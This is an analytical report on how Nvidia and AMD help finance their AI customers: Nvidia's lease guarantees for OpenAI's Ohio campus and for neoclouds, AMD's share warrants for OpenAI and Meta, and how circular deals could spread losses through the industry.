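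Once a guarantee is in force, it is triggered if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease, or otherwise fails to make required payments, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*. Nvidia doesn't have to pay at once. Perera, who read the signed guarantee for the first building, describes notices, time for OpenAI to fix the default, and a period for Nvidia to check the claim. Nvidia can take over the lease, require SB Energy to look for another tenant, start a sale of the building or let the lease end.

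The main payment is a residual value guarantee like the one Meta gave for Hyperion, except that Nvidia isn't the tenant:

payment = guaranteed minimum value − amount recovered from a new tenant or a sale

Suppose OpenAI defaults when the guaranteed minimum for a building is $10 billion. If SB Energy finds a replacement tenant whose lease is worth $6 billion, Nvidia pays the $4 billion difference. If the new lease is worth $10 billion or more, Nvidia pays nothing.

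OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything Nvidia pays. In the example, OpenAI would owe Nvidia $4 billion just after failing to pay its rent. If OpenAI were bankrupt and its creditors received 25 cents on the dollar, Nvidia would get $1 billion back and lose $3 billion. The promise is worth more if OpenAI is only temporarily short of cash.

According to Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, its guarantee covers "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as the residual value. It doesn't cover the full cost of the site or everything OpenAI owes. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* oversimplifies a little by describing the guarantee as a promise about the buildings' value alone.

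Each guarantee can last until the lease's 20th anniversary, but it ends early if OpenAI terminates the lease as the contract allows or achieves a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia will therefore carry the risk during the years when OpenAI is least creditworthy.

In return, the site will host only Nvidia equipment, with limited exceptions. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the first 4.25 gigawatts could bring in as much as $200 billion in revenue. At the July quarter's margin, that would leave about $150 billion after production costs, more than the maximum cost of the guarantees. But Nvidia would probably have made some of those sales anyway, and it would lose later ones if OpenAI failed and nobody replaced it. Exclusivity also generally prevents OpenAI from saving money by filling the campus with cheaper chips from another supplier.

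The guarantees wouldn't make a pause in training cheaper for OpenAI, because OpenAI would have to reimburse Nvidia for any rent Nvidia covered. They would protect SB Energy's lenders more than they would protect OpenAI.

Perera found a clause that lets the landlord sell a building with its lease but keep the right to Nvidia's payments. Suppose SB Energy sold the building in the example, OpenAI defaulted and the new owner could find only the $6 billion tenant to replace it. Nvidia's $4 billion would go to SB Energy, and the new owner and its bank would bear the loss. The buyer has to sign a waiver accepting this before the sale, so it should pay a lower price. No filing shows that a landlord has used the clause.

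### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In July 2026 Nvidia had been considering a much larger promise, a $250 billion guarantee for the Ohio campus and another $350 billion of financing for chips, according to *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026). Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5% on the day the reports appeared, which Fortune (2026) attributes to investors' concerns about circular financing.

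Most of the reduction came from covering less of the campus. If the July plan was for all 8 gigawatts of computing, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $25 billion in the signed guarantees. Nvidia also has the option to support about 3.8 gigawatts more. At the signed guarantees' rate per gigawatt, this would add about $94 billion and bring the total close to $200 billion.

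*Colette Kress, the CFO who challenged Jensen Huang's bets* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Interaksyon, puts the final amount of the reduced plan at $120 billion, but Nvidia's filing gives a contractual limit of $105 billion.

### Promises to neoclouds

In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy, through April 2032, any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to other customers, under an order with an initial value of $6.3 billion. In January 2026 it also bought $2 billion of CoreWeave shares. If demand for computing collapsed, Nvidia could lose money on the shares and also have to pay for the unsold capacity.

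Nvidia's accounts for July 2026 list $36 billion of agreements with neoclouds, which it calls AI clouds. Under these agreements, the neocloud buys Nvidia equipment, and Nvidia commits to rent computing capacity on it. If another customer offers more, the neocloud can sell the capacity to that customer instead. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as others use the capacity, and Nvidia may receive a share of what they pay.

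Suppose Nvidia has promised a neocloud $1 billion a year for the use of one group of chips if no other customer will pay more. In a strong market, a start-up rents the chips for $1.3 billion and Nvidia pays nothing. In a weak market, the best other offer is $600 million, so the neocloud rents them to Nvidia for $1 billion. Nvidia has overpaid by $400 million, though it can use the chips for its own research and would otherwise have had to rent some elsewhere.

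An agreement like this protects the neocloud's lenders from a fall in rents. It could also help an AI developer that wants to be able to pause, because a neocloud that can fall back on Nvidia loses less when a customer leaves and so can offer shorter contracts. Neoclouds may not pass that benefit on to customers, though, particularly while computing is scarce.

Nvidia also guarantees some neoclouds' data center leases. In July its maximum loss on these guarantees was $3.5 billion, and the neoclouds had put a fifth of that, $712 million, into escrow. By November its guarantees outside Ohio had grown to about $13 billion (its $118 billion total minus the Ohio limit). Some of Nvidia's arrangements now cover hardware as well as sites.

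Nscale, a British neocloud, gave Nvidia warrants in exchange for a guarantee. A warrant is a right to buy a company's shares at a set price, sometimes only after stated conditions are met. If Nvidia held warrants to buy 10 million shares at $50 each and the price rose to $80, the warrants would be worth at least $300 million. If the company failed, the warrants would be worthless and Nvidia might also lose money on the guarantee, whereas a cash fee would keep its value. (AMD has done the reverse, offering OpenAI warrants to buy AMD shares.) Nvidia's warrants in public companies were worth $824 million at the end of July.

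Nvidia has also committed to $20 billion of data center leases itself, which it expects to hand over to other companies. The leases run for about 15 years and begin in Nvidia's 2028 and 2029 fiscal years. If it can't find anyone to take them, it will have to pay the rent.

### The $500 billion plan

Nvidia can't finance every customer from its own balance sheet. On August 10, 2026, it announced financing platforms with six financial institutions, including BlackRock, that aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The money is meant to come from outside investors, so it would not be Nvidia's investment or debt. The $500 billion is a target, not the amount investors have committed.

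How much Nvidia might owe depends on whether it backs the loans. Accounts of the plan say Nvidia could choose to provide backstops, but INDmoney, a broker, points out that the August 10 announcement didn't mention them and advises investors to wait for binding agreements. If Nvidia guaranteed the first 10% of losses on $500 billion of loans, it could owe up to $50 billion. Without a guarantee, it would lose only future sales when borrowers failed.

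The plan could still change who bears the risk, because an insurer or pension fund that lends through one of these platforms would take on much the same risks as CoreWeave's lenders. Nvidia's name may make the loan look safer than it is if investors assume a backstop that Nvidia hasn't signed.

### Why Nvidia does it

Nvidia argues that land and electricity are now harder to find than money, and that it can secure good sites where several generations of its chips will run. The electricity grid is strained, and local opposition to data centers is growing. Huang denied that the Ohio deal was circular financing and said Nvidia was using "its scale and long-term visibility" to secure infrastructure for OpenAI. Nvidia estimates that OpenAI could buy about $600 billion of its computing equipment through 2030.

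This explanation is reasonable for Ohio, where Nvidia gets a site that competitors mostly can't use. It is less convincing for the share purchases, because they don't secure a particular building and the customer can spend the cash on wages or interest.

Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). About $203 billion of that falls in the fiscal year ending in January 2028, an average of $51 billion a quarter, compared with production costs of about $29 billion in the October quarter. Nvidia appears to be preparing to sell far more chips, and it will need customers who can pay for them. Some of the agreements allow it to cancel or reschedule before it places firm orders.

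Huang privately worried about those commitments. Hindustan Times' *Before His Ouster, Jensen Huang Belittled the Executive Replacing Him* reports that in August he told senior finance executives that the chip and memory supplies Nvidia had agreed to buy were coming at him like an "avalanche", and that major cloud companies were planning to use other chips. By that account, Nvidia was financing weaker customers partly because it feared losing stronger ones. The account relies on unnamed people, but the growth in supply commitments is in Nvidia's own figures.

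### Whether Nvidia can afford it

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier, and a net profit of $65.3 billion. It expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter. At the October quarter's rate, five months of profit would cover the $105 billion Ohio guarantee. ABC Color reports that Nvidia had made no payments on any of its guarantees by November 17. That is reassuring about the smaller guarantees but is weak evidence about Ohio, where no guarantee has begun.

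The accounts also show Nvidia's growing exposure to other companies' share prices. Its shareholdings, not all of them in customers, were worth about $99 billion at the end of July, up from $40 billion in January. Nvidia couldn't immediately sell $36.9 billion of them because of lock-up agreements, which bar an investor from selling for a set time. Gains on shares made up $23.7 billion, or about a sixth, of its $141.4 billion pre-tax profit in those six months.

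In an AI slump, Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its shareholdings would fall just as neoclouds held it to its capacity promises, and it would still owe its suppliers. The Ohio guarantee therefore looks safer than it is when compared with today's profit. Even so, Nvidia's operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash in the six months to July, and it had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities. It could probably survive a default by OpenAI, though it might have no money to spare for other customers.

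### Nvidia after Huang

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, over a matter unrelated to the financing deals. Nvidia's board made Kress interim chief executive and doesn't intend to reinstate Huang, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). The change may affect customers because Kress had questioned several of the deals.

In the spring, Nvidia executives told possible partners that they could arrange credit support within a couple of weeks, and dozens of companies applied. Nvidia would lower their borrowing costs in exchange for a share of their revenue. Kress asked how Nvidia would choose among the deals, value the guarantees and calculate its return. Nvidia had left these basic questions open while offering to guarantee other companies' debts. Interaksyon reports that she and her staff also clashed with Huang and the sales team over investments in OpenAI and the neocloud Lambda.

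*Nvidia interim CEO Colette Kress challenged Jensen Huang's AI financing bets*, Business Today's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, credits Kress with helping to cut the Ohio commitment. Huang then asked for a way to judge whether each guarantee was worthwhile, taking into account the chip sales it would produce. Nvidia paused some deals and told customers that executives and the board would scrutinize future ones more closely.

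The retreat therefore began before Kress took over, which makes it more likely to last. *'I don't even need you guys'* (Dina, 2026), which also draws on the Journal, reports that Kress is expected to continue the retreat. A venture capital investor told Reuters that nobody but Huang was likely to invest in Nvidia's customers so aggressively.

Kress has publicly defended vendor financing, saying that "some will call this circular financing" but that Nvidia sees it differently and the returns will be excellent. On the November results call, she said Nvidia would examine future deals in detail and give priority to land, power and building shells. That suggests Nvidia will be more willing to guarantee a site it can reserve for its own chips than to buy shares in a struggling neocloud. Nvidia's board is still looking for a permanent chief executive, who could choose differently.

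Nvidia remains bound by the guarantees it has signed, even under a new chief executive. But it can decline to support the second half of the Ohio campus, and it has no duty to join OpenAI's next funding round. Neoclouds that were counting on its backing are more exposed. An AI developer that plans to fund a long pause by raising more money from Nvidia would be relying on support that the company has become more reluctant to give.

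## AMD's share warrants for OpenAI

AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in AI chips, has used shares instead of cash to reward OpenAI for buying its products. In October 2025 it issued OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, almost a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares only as it buys AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises.

AMD would have struggled to match the $30 billion that Nvidia agreed to pay for OpenAI shares. Even in June 2026, AMD had only $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to its quarterly report (AMD, 2026).

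### What OpenAI has to do

The full plan covers 6 gigawatts of AMD's Instinct chips, three times the planned power of Meta's Hyperion campus. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), its notice to regulators about the deal, shows that OpenAI has committed to buy only the first gigawatt. OpenAI can buy the chips itself or through other companies, so a cloud company could pay for chips that count toward OpenAI's share warrants.

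The shares vest, or become OpenAI's to claim, in blocks. The first block vests after AMD has delivered 1 gigawatt of its MI450 chips. The last vests only if OpenAI and its partners have bought all 6 gigawatts and AMD's share price has reached $600. Futuriom's *AMD Expands Market With OpenAI Deal* (2025) quotes AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, as saying that every block has its own price target. OpenAI must then meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can buy the vested shares. AMD blacked out the detailed schedule, so the size of each block and the price targets below $600 are not public.

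The warrant expires on October 5, 2030. OpenAI loses any shares it hasn't earned by then. It would also lose them if AMD ended the supply contract early for cause, such as a serious breach by OpenAI.

### What the shares could be worth

At $600 each, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. The warrant was worth far less on paper when the companies signed it. MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake* gives the last closing price before the announcement. The two November 2026 prices come from Freedom Bunker's *AMD Soars After Blowout $17 Billion Guide* (2026) and Realtid's *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (2026).

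| Date or condition | AMD share price | Value of 160 million shares | Average per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 2025, before the announcement | $164.67 | $26.3bn | $4.4bn |
| November 3, 2026, before AMD's results | $483.90 | $77.4bn | $12.9bn |
| Early November 2026, after the results | About $540 | $86.4bn | $14.4bn |
| Target for the last block | $600 | $96.0bn | $16.0bn |

The first three values are higher than what OpenAI could have collected at those prices, because the last block doesn't vest below $600. The averages also don't show any differences between the blocks.

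### A rebate paid in shares

The warrant gives OpenAI a rebate on its AMD purchases in the form of AMD shares. According to AMD's *Exhibit 4.1*, the text of the warrant, the companies agreed to treat it as a "sales discount or allowance" for tax purposes. The exhibit also describes the warrant as an incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases.

AMD told investors in November 2025 that the deal could bring in well over $100 billion of revenue, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. On $100 billion of sales, the shares would amount to a rebate of 26% at AMD's share price before the announcement and 96% at $600 a share. Even at $600, AMD would still receive the full price of its chips in cash.

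AMD's existing shareholders pay for the rebate through dilution, because each owns a smaller part of the company once AMD issues new shares. AMD had 1.632 billion shares in June 2026. Another 160 million would give OpenAI 8.9% of the enlarged company, and an existing 1% stake would shrink to about 0.91%. If AMD were worth $900 billion, each share would be worth about $502 after the issue instead of $551.

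Shareholders seemed to think the price was worth paying. AMD's shares jumped as much as 37% on the day of the announcement, according to Quartz's *OpenAI signs huge chip deal with AMD, and AMD stock soars*. AMD had been worth $267 billion, so the jump added about $99 billion at its peak that morning, far more than the whole warrant was worth at the new price. Shareholders would also have more than tripled their money by the time the last block vested. But a general boom in AI shares could carry AMD most of the way to $600, and shareholders would then be paying OpenAI for gains it had little to do with.

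AMD might have won some of the orders without the warrant. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research thinks incentives helped with some sales, but he calls pent-up demand for an alternative to Nvidia the "bigger issue", according to Business Standard's *AMD's OpenAI, Meta chip deals trigger $1 billion quarterly charge*.

### How the warrant affects AMD's accounts

US accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a discount. The seller estimates a warrant's value on the grant date and subtracts that amount from revenue as it delivers the products. If AMD sold $10 billion of chips along with a warrant worth $1 billion on the grant date, it would report $9 billion of revenue.

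If the warrant later becomes more valuable, the increase doesn't reduce revenue. AMD currently records its warrants as a liability, so it revalues them every quarter and reports the change separately. In the third quarter of 2026, that produced a charge of $1.097 billion, or 66 cents a share, for the OpenAI warrant and a similar one held by Meta, according to the German market report *AMD* (2026). The charge doesn't reduce AMD's operating profit, which was $2.83 billion, but it is the main reason pre-tax profit was lower, at $1.87 billion. Other gains offset a small part of the charge.

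AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, attributed the charge mainly to the higher share price and to changes in the estimated odds that the customers will meet their conditions. She expects it to grow as the deals progress, according to Ámbito's *El acuerdo de AMD con Meta y OpenAI* (2026). The charge can therefore rise because AMD's business is going well.

The charge uses no cash, and AMD excludes it from adjusted earnings. Those were $2.09 a share in the quarter, compared with $1.46 under standard accounting. Revenue will also reflect only part of the rebate. The original estimate must have been well below $96 billion, because AMD's shares had to more than triple before the last block could vest. Investors who look only at revenue and adjusted earnings will miss most of what the warrants cost.

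### When OpenAI receives cash

AMD never pays OpenAI under the warrant. OpenAI gets cash only when it sells the shares to someone else. Buying all 160 million would cost it $1.6 million, and it can avoid even that by giving up a few shares in a cashless exercise:

shares received = shares claimed × (market price − $0.01) ÷ market price

At $600 a share, OpenAI would give up fewer than 2,700 of its 160 million shares. It could then sell the rest on the stock market, although selling them all quickly would probably push the price down. Until it exercises the warrant, OpenAI can't vote the shares or collect dividends on them, and it generally can't raise money by selling the warrant to an outsider.

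The cash arrives too late to pay for the first gigawatt, because AMD must deliver those chips before any shares vest. It could help pay for later purchases and other bills. Futuriom reports that OpenAI had told investors it could use up $115 billion of cash by 2029. A $96 billion reward would cover more than four-fifths of that amount, though the forecast dates from 2025 and OpenAI's plans have changed since.

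### What a delay would cost OpenAI

OpenAI gets no AMD shares under the warrant until it has bought the chips and met the other conditions, so a delay can be expensive even for a developer with no debt. By contrast, once Nvidia has paid for its shares in OpenAI, OpenAI has the money whether or not it installs its next chips on time.

The cost to OpenAI of delaying a purchase depends on whether it still meets the October 2030 deadline. Suppose the shares vest in six equal blocks of about 26.7 million and AMD trades at $600, so each block is worth $16 billion. If OpenAI buys its last gigawatt six months late but before the deadline, it gets the same shares six months later, which costs it about $600 million at an interest rate of 8%. If it misses the deadline, it loses the whole $16 billion.

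The schedule is fairly tight. AMD began shipping the chips in September 2026, which leaves about four years for all 6 gigawatts, or about 1.5 gigawatts a year. A six-month halt in purchases would take up about an eighth of that time. The two companies can change the warrant by agreement. AMD doesn't have to extend the deadline, though it might do so to keep a large customer.

OpenAI also has a stake in AMD's share price. If news of a long pause in AI development cut the price from $540 to $486, the 160 million shares would lose $8.6 billion in value, and some blocks might no longer meet their price targets. That potential loss gives OpenAI less reason to announce such a pause, or to support rules that slow the whole industry's spending on chips. This effect is probably weaker than in 2025, because AMD now has several other large AI customers.

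Pausing training would not necessarily delay the shares. The purchase milestones depend on how many chips OpenAI and its partners buy, not on how they use them. OpenAI could stop training a model, keep taking deliveries and use the new chips to serve customers. This would fail only if the blacked-out conditions required a particular use, or if OpenAI no longer needed the chips or could not afford them.

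Another reasonable objection is that nothing obliges OpenAI to earn the reward. After the first gigawatt, it can stop buying AMD chips and owe AMD nothing under the warrant. Failing to earn a block of shares isn't a default, doesn't break a loan covenant and doesn't give any lender the right to demand repayment. A developer that gives up a possible $16 billion is much safer than one that misses a $1 billion payment to its cloud supplier. OpenAI can also sell any shares it has already earned to pay for a pause.

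The warrant isn't a fixed obligation, but it rewards OpenAI for taking on fixed obligations. To earn each block of shares, OpenAI or a cloud company working for it has to buy another gigawatt of chips, and may borrow or sign a long contract to do so. If OpenAI signed contracts that it could pay for only by selling AMD shares, missing the warrant's milestones would leave it unable to pay.

### AMD's agreement with Meta

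AMD made almost the same offer to Meta in February 2026. The terms in the table come from the two notices to regulators, the second of which is AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the warrant | October 5, 2025 | February 23, 2026 |
| Shares | Up to 160 million at $0.01 | Up to 160 million at $0.01 |
| Purchases needed for all the shares | 6 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts |
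| Binding purchase | First gigawatt | First gigawatt |
| Highest share-price target | $600 | $600 |
| Separate test of AMD's share performance | Yes | No |
| Expiry | October 5, 2030 | February 23, 2031 |

Business Standard reports that Meta's warrant has no share-price thresholds, but AMD's notice lists them. The newspaper may have confused the thresholds with the separate performance test, which applies only to OpenAI.

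Business Standard puts Meta's spending on AMD chips at up to $60 billion over five years, while Fortune (2026) puts it at up to $100 billion. At $600 a share, Meta's warrant would be worth more than the lower estimate and almost as much as the higher one. If OpenAI and Meta earned all their shares, they would together own about 16% of AMD.

The incentive should matter less to Meta, whose business brings in enough cash to pay for a delay without selling AMD shares.

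Other chipmakers have copied the idea. Business Standard reports that Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and that Marvell and Qualcomm gave warrants to Google and Amazon.

### AMD's guarantees and investments

AMD also guarantees some of its customers' debts, though on a much smaller scale than Nvidia. In June 2026 it could have lost at most $4.1 billion on guarantees of its partners' data center leases, which run for up to 15 years. In return, AMD sometimes receives warrants to buy the partner's shares, as Nvidia did from Nscale.

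Like Nvidia, AMD has promised to rent computing from cloud companies, and its commitment shrinks if they sell the capacity to others. These promises are part of $30.3 billion of purchase commitments, which also cover components and software. After June, AMD committed to invest up to another $5 billion in other companies by the end of 2028 if certain conditions are met. It also signed $9.5 billion of data center leases for itself after June. It has also agreed to invest in Anthropic as part of a deal to sell chips to Anthropic.

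If a partner went bankrupt in an AI slump, AMD's guarantees might require it to pay the partner's landlord in cash while its own sales were falling. If OpenAI stopped buying chips in the same slump, AMD would lose the sales but wouldn't have to issue the remaining shares under the warrants. The warrants would therefore put less strain on AMD in a crisis than guarantees of the same size, which matters because its free cash flow was only $554 million in the third quarter of 2026.

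### Progress on the first gigawatt

AMD has kept to its plan to start deliveries in the second half of 2026. It shipped its first complete racks of AI chips, which it calls Helios, in the third quarter, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AMD (Q3 Results)*. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle were among the early users.

The first racks provide far less than a full gigawatt. No shares had vested by June 27, before MI450 shipments began, and in November Hu was still telling analysts that the customers would have to meet the vesting conditions. AMD expects to say more in 2027 about when they might do so. Until shares vest, OpenAI has no AMD stock to sell if it needs money to pay for a delay.

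## What makes a deal circular and how losses would spread

Nvidia and AMD both help customers pay for their chips. Such a deal is circular when a supplier funds or guarantees a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Bloomberg Law's *Circular AI Deals Threaten to Trip Transfer Pricing Rules* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which a company invests in a business that then becomes a significant customer. Depending on the definition, published estimates of circular deals run from just over $100 billion for the whole industry to almost $700 billion for Nvidia alone.

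### Which deals count

| Arrangement | Circular? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chipmaker lends a customer $1 billion to buy its chips | Yes | The customer can spend the loan only on those chips |
| A cloud company buys shares in a developer, which has no duty to rent its computing | Partly, if the developer rents some anyway | The developer can spend the cash on computing, wages or anything else |
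| A chipmaker guarantees a customer's debt and never has to pay | Yes, though none of its cash moves | An outside lender supplies the money because the chipmaker bears the risk |
| A developer buys shares in its chip supplier | No | The money goes from customer to supplier |
| A landlord gets most of its rent from one developer | No | The landlord depends on the developer but has not funded it |

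An ordinary supplier loan and a car maker's loan to a driver are both circular by this definition. Neither is alarming in itself. The driver, for example, repays the loan from wages that don't depend on the car maker. A supplier should worry when its customer can repay old loans only by taking out new ones.

Share stakes are harder to classify because nobody can trace which dollar paid for what. In February 2026 Amazon announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, with $15 billion up front and the rest subject to conditions. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud, according to Világgazdaság's *Egymásnak adják a milliárdokat az AI-óriások* (2026). If OpenAI spent all of Amazon's investment on Amazon's cloud, it would still need $88 billion from elsewhere to cover the $138 billion total. So at most $50 billion of that spending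 is circular, and less if OpenAI uses some of the investment for other things.

A chipmaker's guarantee can make a sale possible even if it never costs the chipmaker anything. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr called such guarantees an "indirect form of circular financing" in a November 2026 speech quoted in Richter (2026).

### Fraud, double counting and dependence

Critics of circular deals often suspect that the revenue is fake. In *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2025) distinguishes vendor financing from round-tripping, which looks similar. In his example of round-tripping, two start-ups secretly agree to buy advertising from each other. Both report higher revenue, neither earns a profit, and investors who look only at sales overvalue them. Round-tripping is illegal because the companies collude in secret, and Smith says it happened occasionally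 during the dot-com boom. In vendor financing, the seller delivers a product that the customer can use to earn money from other people. Nvidia and AMD have also reported their support for customers in public filings.

Adding up the revenues of companies that buy from one another counts some of the money twice. If OpenAI pays Oracle $10 billion and Oracle spends $6 billion of that on Nvidia's chips, Oracle and Nvidia correctly report $16 billion of revenue between them, but OpenAI has spent only $10 billion. Totals that mix different kinds of figure, as some totals for OpenAI's commitments do, are just as misleading. In October 2025 Microsoft valued its 27% stake in OpenAI at about $135 billion, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, but only the $250 billion is money that anyone had agreed to pay.

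Companies can also depend on each other without any circular financing. Oracle, for example, would be in trouble if OpenAI stopped paying, whether or not Oracle had helped fund OpenAI.

### The accounts of a simple loop

A hypothetical chipmaker with a 70% gross margin keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. It buys $10 billion of new shares in a cloud start-up, which spends the whole amount on chips that cost the chipmaker $3 billion to make. The table shows how the chipmaker's accounts change, leaving out tax and other costs.

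| Step | Cash | Shares it owns | Stock of chips | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker buys the shares | −$10bn | +$10bn | No change | None |
| Start-up buys the chips | +$10bn | No change | −$3bn | +$7bn |
| After both steps | No change | +$10bn | −$3bn | +$7bn |

The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $7 billion of profit, yet it has no more cash than before. It has exchanged chips that cost it $3 billion for shares that it values at $10 billion in its accounts. If the two companies belonged to one group, the group's accounts would show no sale, because the group would only have moved chips from one of its companies to the other.

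The chipmaker's final profit depends on whether the start-up's customers pay enough to make the shares valuable.

| Final value of the shares | Gain or loss on the shares | Total profit, including $7bn on the chips |
|---|---|---|
| $15bn | +$5bn | $12bn |
| $10bn | None | $7bn |
| $3bn | −$7bn | None |
| $0 | −$10bn | −$3bn |

If end customers pay, the deal has worked and the start-up can buy its next chips with their money. If they don't, the chipmaker has given away chips that cost it $3 billion. At a 70% margin, the shares can lose 70% of their value before the chipmaker loses money, but at a 20% margin they could lose only 20%. As with a loan, the loss is larger if another buyer would have paid cash for the same chips.

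The larger danger is to the chipmaker's shareholders. The profit appears in the first year, but the loss may not appear until several years later. In the meantime, investors who expect $7 billion of profit every year and value the company at 25 times its profit will add $175 billion to its market value. If the start-up then fails and orders nothing more, the chipmaker will have lost $3 billion on the deal, but its shareholders could lose $175 billion.

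Nvidia's sales are much less circular than this example. Its revenue was $81.6 billion in the three months to April 2026 (Wang and Chen, 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*) and higher in the next three. Even if all of the $42.4 billion it spent on shares in other companies in those six months had come back as orders, Nvidia's own investments would have paid for no more than 26% of its sales. The true figure is lower, because some of the companies weren't customers and others also had wages to pay. But this calculation leaves out any chips that customers bought with loans Nvidia had guaranteed.

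### How large the practice is

The most detailed count comes from economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. Their bulletin of October 1, 2026 covers 1,246 AI companies and 972 investment links between them from 2021 to 2025, according to Lee (2026), in *AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가*. They found that 55.2% of the money invested in AI companies came from other AI companies.

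That 55.2% includes money from investors that sell nothing to the companies they back, although some headlines treated all of it as circular. The BIS economists call a deal circular only if the investor and the company also trade with each other. Such deals made up 16.1% of investments between AI companies by number and 46.4% by value, so they were larger on average than the others. Multiplying 55.2% by 46.4% suggests that circular deals supplied about 26% of all the money invested in AI companies.

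Even 26% is probably too high. Boursorama's *L'IA se finance à 55% en circuit fermé* explains that the study counts an entire funding round as circular when one of the investors also trades with the company. It would therefore count all $122 billion of OpenAI's 2026 round because Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion of it, even though some of the other investors sell OpenAI nothing. Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics* reports that a commercial link at any point from 2021 to 2025 was enough, so the trade could come years after the investment.

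The BIS also counts a deal as circular when a customer invests in its supplier, perhaps to secure scarce memory chips. The supplier had invested in its customer in 64% of the circular relationships, so the definition used here would cover roughly that share.

Financing between suppliers and customers seems to be several times more common in AI than in other industries. In a large sample of American companies, only 3.3% of relationships between suppliers and customers came with a share stake, while in AI computing and infrastructure, 15.2% came with some kind of financing. The two measures may not match exactly.

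Barr said that hyperscalers and chipmakers had put over $100 billion into the shares of AI developers and cloud start-ups. This appears to be what the investors paid, which would explain how the total can be lower than the value of Microsoft's OpenAI stake alone. It leaves out loans, guarantees and promises to rent computing.

The highest estimate of Nvidia's vendor financing comes from the research firm MacroStrategy, which puts it at just under $700 billion, up 1,600% in three years. The Financial Times columnist Rana Foroohar cites this estimate in *This is the problem with the circular AI economy*. Nvidia's own figures for its shareholdings, guarantees, unpaid customer bills, capacity agreements with neoclouds, planned share purchases and data center leases add up to only about $370 billion. Even that includes shares in companies that aren't customers and bills that will be paid within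 weeks. The rest of the $700 billion may come from Nvidia's orders to its own suppliers or from the $500 billion it hopes outside investors will lend, neither of which is money Nvidia has provided to a customer.

| Source | Figure | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barr | Over $100bn | Share purchases by hyperscalers and chipmakers in developers and cloud start-ups | Leaves out guarantees and other support |
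| BIS | 55.2% | Investment in AI companies that came from other AI companies | Includes investors that don't trade with the company |
| BIS | 46.4% | Part of that investment where the two sides also trade | Counts whole funding rounds |
| MacroStrategy | Almost $700bn | Nvidia's vendor financing | Far more than Nvidia's reported support for customers |

Barr's figure is the best minimum estimate of the cash that suppliers have put in. It is much too low as an estimate of the risk they have taken on, because Nvidia's Ohio guarantee alone could cost up to $105 billion.

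### How one missed payment would spread

Consider a large AI developer that can no longer pay its cloud bill.

| Who is hit | First loss | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud supplier | The developer's monthly fees | It still owes rent and interest, and may own shares in the developer |
| Landlord | Rent, if the cloud supplier falls behind too | Few other tenants want a data center in a slump |
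| Chipmaker | The developer's next orders | Its shares in the developer fall, and its guarantees may fall due |
| Lenders | Interest and principal | The chips and buildings they could seize are losing value |

Share and bond prices would fall first, within minutes of the news. The cloud supplier might keep paying its own rent for months, and a chipmaker's guarantee could take even longer to pay out.

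Circular deals make the chipmaker less able to rescue other customers. Suppose it can normally spare $30 billion a year for struggling customers, of which $20 billion is cash from sales and $10 billion is shares in the developer that it could sell. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses $12 billion of cash from orders and pays $8 billion under guarantees, and its shares in the developer become worthless. It then has nothing to spare for the next customer. If outside investors had bought the shares and given the guarantees, the chipmaker would still have the $10 billion it spent on the shares and $8 billion of cash from sales.

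According to Liu and Mishra in *Who's paying whom?*, Nvidia owns shares in the Australian data center builder Firmus, supplies the technology for its data centers, and has agreed to rent up to $30 billion of capacity in Indonesia over six years. OpenAI is an anchor customer at Firmus's Malaysian sites. If OpenAI failed, Firmus would lose a major customer while Nvidia, its other major customer as well as its shareholder and supplier, was absorbing losses of its own.

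A developer that needed its suppliers' money to sustain a long pause would face the same problem in a slump. A pause wouldn't start this chain of losses by itself if the developer kept paying its bills, but investors might still sell AI shares if they expected slower growth.

Poor disclosure would make the losses harder to contain. In its annual report in June 2026, the BIS described deals that mix shares, debt and supply contracts on terms that companies often disclose poorly, according to Quartz (2026). The BIS also warned that companies could pledge the same asset more than once. If two lenders each lent $700 million against the same $1 billion contract, both would think they were fully covered, but they would recover only about 71 cents on the dollar. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) reports that the BIS thought an AI bust could disrupt credit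 markets as badly as the 2008 crisis did.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in September 2026 that circular structures could increase losses, Lee reports. The Reserve Bank of Australia saw "pockets" of higher-risk companies that relied on opaque or circular funding, and the International Monetary Fund has flagged the practice too, according to Shaping Tomorrow.

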